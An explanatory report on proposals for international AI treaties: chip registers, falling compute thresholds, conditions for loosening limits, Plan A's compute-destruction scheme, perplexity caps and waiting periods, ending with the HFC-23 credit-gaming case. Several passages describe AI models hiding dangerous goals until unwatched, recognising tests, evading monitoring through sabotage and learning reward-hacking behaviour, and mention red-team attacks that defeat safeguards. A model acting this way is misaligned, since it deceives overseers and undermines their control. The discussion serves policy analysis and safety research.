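The EU AI Act deals with older models in the opposite way. As adopted in 2024, its Article 111 gave developers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 two more years, until 2 August 2027, to comply, after which they have the same duties as other developers. A grace period works for these duties because a developer can test an old model, document it and secure its weights years after training it. It would not work for a ban on training above a certain size, because extra time cannot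 bring an oversized model into compliance. Governments could order companies to delete such models, but that would not remove copies already published.

### Chips from before the agreement

Governments can do more about existing chips than about existing models, because chips are physical objects that nobody can copy. The draft lets owners keep their chips but puts them under supervision. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, it must give the technical body a register of the chips with their location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

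Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips from owners who preferred to sell.

The 120 days look optimistic, because Scher and colleagues estimate in an appendix that registering clusters of 16 H100s would take until the second year. They estimate that governments could register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth.

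They would have to find a great many chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

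Even when a chip's buyer is known, its location may not be. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. In one test, an automatic classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one of 100 fits into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of 10,000 rests on that single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

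Even MIRI's starting threshold is too low to enforce by satellite. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and the parties would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections to find it.

### When the limit reaches home computers

Lowering the threshold makes the search harder. At the start, 16 unmonitored chips would need two years to reach the ban, but if the ban falls threefold a year and the cluster limit stays at 16, that protection soon disappears. To preserve it, the parties would have to reduce the cluster limit at the same rate:

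| Years after the start | Ban (FLOP) | Days for 16 H100s to reach the ban | Cluster limit that keeps the two-year wait (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 731 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 | 0.2 |

The cluster limit falls below a single H100 after about two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses for all training, the limit would reach them after about two years.

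Owners of clusters below 16 chips would not have had to declare them, so after the first cut in the limit, governments would have to find machines that no treaty body had counted. Scher and colleagues suggest the limit might have to drop to 8 H100s, but expect that finding clusters below 100 would already be difficult. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, cutting the limit from 16 to 8 would offset only about seven and a half months of progress. The researchers also doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

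The alternative is to hold the cluster limit at 16 and accept more risk each year. After three years, someone with 16 unregistered chips could break the ban in less than a month. That person would still need the latest methods, which the agreement would by then have made illegal to develop or share. The resulting model would also be only as capable as one from the agreement's first day. Whether such a model is dangerous depends on how well the drafters chose the first threshold.

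The research limits matter more here than any rule for changing the thresholds. If they held progress to 1.3-fold a year, the cluster limit would take more than ten years to fall to one chip. If they failed, it would fall that far before the first review conference, which the draft schedules for the third year.

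## Proposals to loosen limits as safety improves

Governments that accept a falling cap will want to know when it could rise again, and earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, had an expiry date, and several others let a member leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. These withdrawal clauses don't include a way for members to decide that the danger has passed.

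### Finke's seven conditions

Finke scores possible conditions for relaxing limits on four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. Accuracy and verifiability tend to trade off against each other. An accurate condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to meet it only on paper and others try to keep it from being met. A condition preserves sovereignty if each government keeps a plausible way out, without which Finke expects more cheating. It has precedent if earlier treaties successfully used something similar.

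| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
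| Conditions written later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke's discussion rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but the table rates it as medium. An agreement with no condition would end only when every party consented, so it could outlast the danger. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing for a jump. Withdrawal after extraordinary events is weak evidence about whether AI has become safe, and other members may not accept it. For example, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

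A lack of incidents with today's AI models is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, but it is often unclear whether the AI, its user or its maker was at fault, so the high score for verifiability looks generous. A global AI project, in which a single international developer replaces competing companies, would be easy to observe. However, states would have to create an organisation that might become stronger than any one of them, and if the treaty required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

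Progress in preparedness covers alignment, defences against misuse, and governments' plans for job losses and other upheavals. It scores best on accuracy, which Finke ranks above sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke thinks nobody can yet specify how much progress would be enough, and so recommends deciding later. Finke's proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the parties could accept or reject them.

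A member could withdraw earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based that period on a scenario in which an outside state acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such build so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond about when the outsider could start training. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

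### Evidence that AI has become safer

Scher and colleagues are no more exact about what the parties should look for before lifting the limits. Finke quotes three of their conditions: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people), strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that proceeds "with due caution". Scher and colleagues do not say how large the consensus must be or how anyone would measure caution.

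The obvious objection is that researchers have no agreed test for alignment. Finke sketches three possible tests without recommending any. One would require researchers to extract the algorithm that a model had learned and prove mathematically that it met written safety requirements, which many developers consider intractable. Another would require them to list every concept, or "feature", that a model uses and show that these explain its output. Many researchers work on this, but they have not agreed on a precise standard for success.

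The third test is the easiest to run. Well-paid testers would spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a model produce harmful content. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none defeated its safeguards on all ten test cases, though they often succeeded on some. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on every case within five days. A treaty that raised its cap based on the first result would have done so too soon. The test also covers only resistance to misuse, not whether the model has dangerous goals of its own.

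Dangerous goals are harder to test for because a capable model might hide them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, makes this point in the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A model that knew its goals differed from its makers' might behave well until it no longer had to. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than a measurement such as falling chlorine in the atmosphere, because chlorine levels do not change in response to being measured.

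The parties could instead ask a council of experts for an overall judgment, such as the probability of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or accept more risk than the council would. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

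### Plan A and its rising ceiling

The most detailed proposal for loosening limits is Plan A, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026 as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story about what they think governments should do, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

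The scenario raises the limits over time because its writers doubt that a standstill would last. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that arms treaties break down, and New START, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. He also expects better algorithms to eventually let a university train dangerous models. The scenario assumes that governments can trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The tracing figure may be optimistic, since the estimate by Koopmanschap and Barten would leave about 5 per cent untraced.

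Under the deal, governments move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. They limit what the models can do much more tightly than how much compute exists. Alexander describes a moving ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. *Forethought's* account of the compute figures, which quotes one of the scenario's supplements, shows how differently the two quantities move:

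| Period | Capability | World stock of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–2033 | Ceiling rises in both countries at the same rate | Grows about fivefold a year |
| 2034–2040 | Rises to the level of top human experts, then a pause | Grows 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year |
| From 2040 | AI systems judged to be aligned take over the most sensitive powers, and superintelligence follows | Not given |

Economic growth slows in the later period partly because governments issue tradable permits for compute and robots to limit it to about one doubling a year.

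According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and a body called the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. In the interview, Kokotajlo describes a looser arrangement, in which each country regulates its own companies and the others can see everything and object. When governments disagree, a joint body can refuse permission, but under Kokotajlo's arrangement a foreign government can only put pressure on the national regulator.

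A higher ceiling requires stronger evidence of safety. Up to the level of top human experts, the safety case rests on control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned. Models from different companies watch one another, and specialist teams repeatedly try to defeat the monitoring. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Kokotajlo thinks such safeguards can work at this level because human experts can still judge whether the models' work is correct.

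The authors do not expect control methods to contain a superintelligence. They would first use the pause to make expert-level models that are honest in practice, checking this with interpretability tools and repeated changes to the training. Large numbers of those models would then work on alignment, ideally on new kinds of AI whose good behaviour researchers could prove. If that failed, the governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

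### Destroying the new compute

A pause of this kind leaves the world with far more chips than it had at the start. If the deal collapsed, countries could race to superintelligence faster than if they had never signed. Under the proposal, each side would therefore be able to destroy the compute the other has built since the deal, an arrangement the paper calls mutually assured compute destruction.

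The proposal combines two methods. New American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo expects the owner would destroy the chips rather than let a rival capture them. Each country would keep about as much compute as it had before the deal.

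Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that governments would go through with the plan. He estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The scenario estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies could also start using all the published algorithms that the Consortium had banned.

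Davidson points out that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is an argument against the plan. A nuclear power hesitates to strike because its rival would strike back. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. One of Davidson's remedies is to let AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

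Kokotajlo replies that the cost of destroying compute should be high, so that governments do not destroy each other's over a tariff. He accepts that they might hesitate when a danger seemed real but unlikely. He also calls Davidson's alternative, which would stop chip production and let algorithms improve slowly, a very reasonable plan. He prefers to let compute grow because governments can destroy chips but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. More compute would also help if the safest kind of AI turned out to need ten times as much of it. Davidson's strongest response is that governments can limit chips first and build more later, but if they build first, they would have to give up hugely valuable property to change course.

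Others object to publishing the research. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one critic argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research for the same reason. The AI Futures Project answered that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to assess risks and safety cases. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it secretly.

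Nate Soares of MIRI doubts the value of using expert-level AI. In remarks collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working on alignment with AI help would probably settle on wrong answers and press on. Kokotajlo similarly worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. He hopes that published training records and criticism from rival companies would reduce this risk, and says that anyone who finds it intolerable should prefer a complete shutdown. His group considers a shutdown a serious option that might even be better than Plan A, but expects it to be less stable.

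### When two governments read the same evidence differently

Suppose that after several years under an agreement, an American company asks to train a model beyond the current limit. Testers have made 10,000 attempts to sneak sabotage past the monitoring of existing models, and four succeeded. Interpretability tools have found no hidden goals. The US government considers this good enough. The Chinese government thinks four is too many and doubts that the tools would find a well-hidden goal.

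Either reading is reasonable, but each government also has a motive for its own. China is behind, and two more years would help it catch up. The United States would like to use its lead before it shrinks. Neither government can therefore tell whether the other's position comes from the evidence or from self-interest. More tests of the same kind would not settle the dispute, because the two governments disagree about how much such tests can show.

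Under Finke's plan, a long dispute would favour the United States. If the dispute prevents agreement on the relaxation conditions, the limits end after the fifth year unless both governments extend them. To prevent that, China would have to accept conditions it thought too weak or offer something in return for two more years. If the two governments had already agreed on conditions and the new organisation then sided with China, the United States could try to present the dispute as an extraordinary event and leave after four months. China therefore couldn't delay for long, but its genuine warnings would also have little effect.

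Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, raising the threshold requires the consent of both governments, so China could refuse. It would lose nothing by refusing, and could do so year after year whether or not it believed its own argument. The cap would protect everyone if China was right about the risk, but if the evidence of safety was good, the United States would have to offer China something in return for its consent or leave on the draft's strict withdrawal terms. A government that expected never to get that consent would have a growing reason to cheat.

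Under Plan A, the two governments should raise the ceiling together, but Kokotajlo describes what happens if one goes ahead alone. The American regulator approves the run, and China protests and perhaps imposes tariffs. China's last resort is to destroy the new American compute, which would mean losing its own. A government that was only stalling would be unlikely to do this, so the scheme filters out insincere objections better than a veto does, but it also filters out moderate, honest ones. If Beijing put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, it might badly want two more years of research and still not wreck its economy to get them.

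The threat is also weakest coming from the country that is behind. In the scenario, China has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. Davidson calculates that if both destroyed what they had built since the deal, China would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. The United States could more credibly threaten to destroy compute in response to a Chinese training run, because the destruction would widen its lead.

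## Limits based on perplexity: the proposals of November and December 2026

A capability ceiling like Plan A's needs a measure of capability that rivals can share. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Within two weeks the AI Futures Project and Anthropic had replied, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a different way to slow development.

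### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score a model, researchers give it a text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

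and perplexity is e raised to that power. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pre-training loss, and its unit is the nat.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.05, and −ln 0.05 is about 3 nats. Dividing by the four tokens gives a log-perplexity of about 0.75 and a perplexity of about 2.1, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better models score lower, so a cap on capability is a minimum log-perplexity, and the parties loosen the cap by lowering that minimum.

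To predict text well, a model needs to know more than grammar. To guess the next line of a program, for example, it needs some idea of what the program does. Predicting data is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI gets most of its intelligence from training a compressor on a vast amount of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of the result.

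OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and Pachocki published its figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, so the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

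A clear advantage of limiting perplexity instead of compute in a treaty is that the parties need not tighten the limit as pre-training methods improve, because perplexity measures the trained model. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a post reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). But before a training run starts, developers can only forecast its loss, so inspectors would have to test the model during training and stop the run at the limit.

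### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set further limits. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

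OpenAI's chief scientist expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes in full. He does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment audits to work less well on such models, which will more often recognise when they are being tested. He offered the range as a forecast, not as the limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that the chief scientist gave neither a first limit nor a start date.

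The milestone is a condition for relaxing the limit, which by default stays in place until developers meet it. But Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether they had, and every developer waiting to train its next model would want the answer to be yes. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks researchers are unlikely to find strong evidence soon that resuming is safe. If he is right, the first limit would either last a very long time or be relaxed on weak evidence.

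Pachocki himself names four weaknesses of perplexity, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Developers' scores are hard to compare with one another.
- A score does not tell evaluators which abilities to test for.
- It misses any progress made outside pre-training.
- Nobody knows its floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, since part of any text is unpredictable.

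Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project worry little about the unknown floor or the missing link to specific abilities. These problems make it hard to decide when a limit should start, but the group thinks developers should slow down now anyway.

### The essay of 30 November

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then proposed a more general version of the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build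 superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Growing human ability is an unusual reason to loosen a limit, but it makes some sense, since people who were better at checking AI systems' work could presumably oversee stronger systems. However, a limit set relative to people also needs a measure of human ability, and perplexity is a poor one because people don't judge scientists or inspectors by how well they predict the next token.

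The essay has no figure for the first limit and no timetable, and Altman and Brockman did not say who would check developers' compliance or what would happen to those that broke the rules. They argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and that pausing its top models in September had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. But without checks, a cautious company would have to trust the scores its rivals reported.

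Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to an existing government initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He wrote that developers had agreed under the accord to establish safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could help. Pachocki continued to argue for the proposal in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 7 December, saying that "we must establish a stopping point".

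### Comparing one developer's score with another's

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 910 nats. If the first company's software splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second's into 1,800, the first model scores 910 ÷ 1,300 = 0.70 and the second about 0.51. Under a limit of 0.70, the first company would be exactly at the limit and the second far past it, although neither model is better. To comply, the second company would have to use a worse model, with a total loss of 1,260 nats, 38 per cent higher.

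A gap of 0.19 is very large on this scale, since OpenAI's score improved by only about 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the models that began solving open mathematical problems.

Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a comparison that ignored this difference would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI researchers quickly answered that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Davidmanheim also thought it was bad manners for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

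The parties could easily fix the arithmetic by dividing the total by the number of bytes or characters in the text, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. If the text in the example is 4,550 bytes long, both models score 0.20 nats per byte.

They would also have to use the same text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but each company tests its models on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the two curves fall, but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. That party would also need access to each company's unreleased models as they come out of pre-training, which may be harder to get.

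OpenAI's own record has similar problems. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was partly an artefact, since newer models train more heavily on code and the test consists of code. Ivanov found some evidence against that in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He scored 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, correcting for differences in tokenization, and the choice of text made little difference to his results.

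### Progress after pre-training

Kaplan values loss as a research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists his examples, in which a higher index means a more capable model:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
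|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more training after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

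A limit on perplexity would restrain developers more now than it would have in 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so such a limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Since GPT-5.3 the score has been improving again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as rare evidence from a closed company that pre-training still brings gains.

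Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift its score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. The third is that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". That fear is plausible, because a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to score well without doing what its makers intended.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted a line that predicted each open model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity the models still gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open models gained 13.3 overall. A cap on perplexity would thus at most halve the speed of progress (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent of the original speed). The real effect would probably be smaller, because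 these developers were free to improve pre-training, and under a cap they would move their researchers and chips to the methods that remained legal.

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Evasion and research speed are closer to what governments fear than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure, so the parties would have more to argue about when revising a limit.

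### The AI Futures Project's alternative

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it but think other methods would work better, and they would want a reasonable third party to administer it.

They point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch something that crude, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler tricks. In some cases nobody could say whether a developer was cheating, for example if it switched from training models to predict the next token to training them to predict several at once.

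They worry more about overhang, the build-up of unused progress that Davidson also fears under Plan A. A company that broke the limit could quickly return close to the old trend, and a rival could steal its unused algorithms in the meantime. Pachocki's rule would leave a smaller overhang than a cap on all capability, because companies could still use their advances in post-training. But companies could also use those advances to get around the limit. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers.

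An overhang does harm only if the later burst outweighs the time gained. This is another reason to loosen a limit in small steps, each of which would release only part of the backlog. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pre-training algorithms, much as MIRI's draft would.

Their group had published its own plan four days before Pachocki's essay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that it uses to make AI more capable. The company would log and classify every job on its chips, publish the totals about every two weeks, and let an independent auditor check them. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of compute, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence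 explosion by about a year, and say governments should use that time to negotiate something more durable.

This avoids the problem of scoring models, and a single rule covers pre-training, post-training and experiments. The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define precisely. Some safety research also makes models better. In a fuller version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. The plan creates its own overhang, because a company that abandoned it could immediately switch all its chips back to research.

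### Amodei's waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines American legislation to bring this about. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Among other measures, he proposes that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

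A waiting period limits the pace of AI progress but not the level of capability. Companies could make models as capable as they could manage, but they would have to wait before using each one to help build the next. Nobody would have to agree on a maximum score or on evidence that AI had become safe, so the two governments whose dispute was described in the last section would have nothing to veto. The weakness is that the wait would end whether or not safety research had caught up. Officials would also have to judge which models were significantly better and inspect what companies used them for.

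The wait slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found a delay of about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, got broadly similar results for a 60 to 90 day wait, with a median delay of about two months before AI research is fully automated and 3.5 to 5 months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The agreement adds little evidence, because Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and used the same model.

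Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days if companies kept it up. Anthropic also postponed a pre-training run by six weeks, which Lifland expects to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research continued. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85.

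A short wait suits a country that fears losing its lead. If Chinese developers did not wait, Lifland's proposed wait of 3.5 to 5 months would use up half or more of the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

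## Manipulating the numbers that trigger a change

Kaplan's objection that a developer can shift its perplexity score applies to any number that moves a limit, because everyone under the limit has a reason to influence that number. They can report a false number, as Germany did with the tonnage of its battleships. They can also change the thing being measured and then report it accurately, which is harder to stop because nobody has lied. Factories that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas did this on a large scale.

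### Carbon credits for HFC-23

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce some HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could earn credits by burning the HFC-23 instead of releasing it. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own emissions targets. Each tonne burned earned 11,700 credits, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

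The scheme's drafters foresaw that factories might make extra gas just to burn it, so they set two limits based on each factory's production from 2000 to 2004. A factory could earn credits only up to its highest yearly output of HCFC-22 in that period. The credited waste ratio, the HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22, was capped at the factory's lowest yearly ratio in that period or 3 per cent, whichever was smaller.

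These limits stopped a factory from gaining by raising its waste ratio above the credited level, but a factory still lost money if its ratio fell below that level. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with a credited ratio of 3 per cent could burn 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn about 3.5 million credits. If it cut the ratio to 1.1 per cent, it would earn only 1.3 million. *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2011) gives a range of credit prices starting at $13. At that price, the factory would lose about $29 million a year by cutting its ratio.

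The campaign group CDM Watch, now Carbon Market Watch, checked the factories' conduct using the reports they had filed to claim credits. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) covers 19 registered projects and 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, waste ratios ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent and often varied considerably from year to year. Of the 17 factories that had received credits, 11 then kept their ratio at or just above the credited level, which is unlikely to be chance.

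Two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, provided stronger evidence. Each had used up its allowance early and could earn nothing for the rest of the year. During those months both produced much less waste gas per tonne, and the rate at one fell to 1.1 per cent. This evidence rests on only two monitoring periods, but each factory is compared with itself, so differences in equipment between factories cannot explain the result. Another Chinese factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its credited output, shut down in April 2008 and resumed on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

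The scheme's methodology panel confirmed these cases but found that some factories behaved differently. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, 14 of the 19 factories produced the most in the last baseline year. They may have raised output to earn more credits later, but demand was growing and some had just switched from making CFCs. The panel also noticed that no rule stopped an operator from measuring the gas several times and reporting the most profitable result.

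Economists later questioned how much harm this did. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 of the projects, 11 of them in China. In their middle scenario, the factories earned credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have produced, but they also destroyed about the same amount without credit, because the scenario assumes their output would have grown without the scheme while the credited amount stayed fixed. The result depends heavily on that assumed growth, and under their other assumptions it ranges from 8,000 tonnes of extra emissions to 34,000 tonnes saved. The factories did respond to the incentive, but a cautious baseline may have offset the effect.

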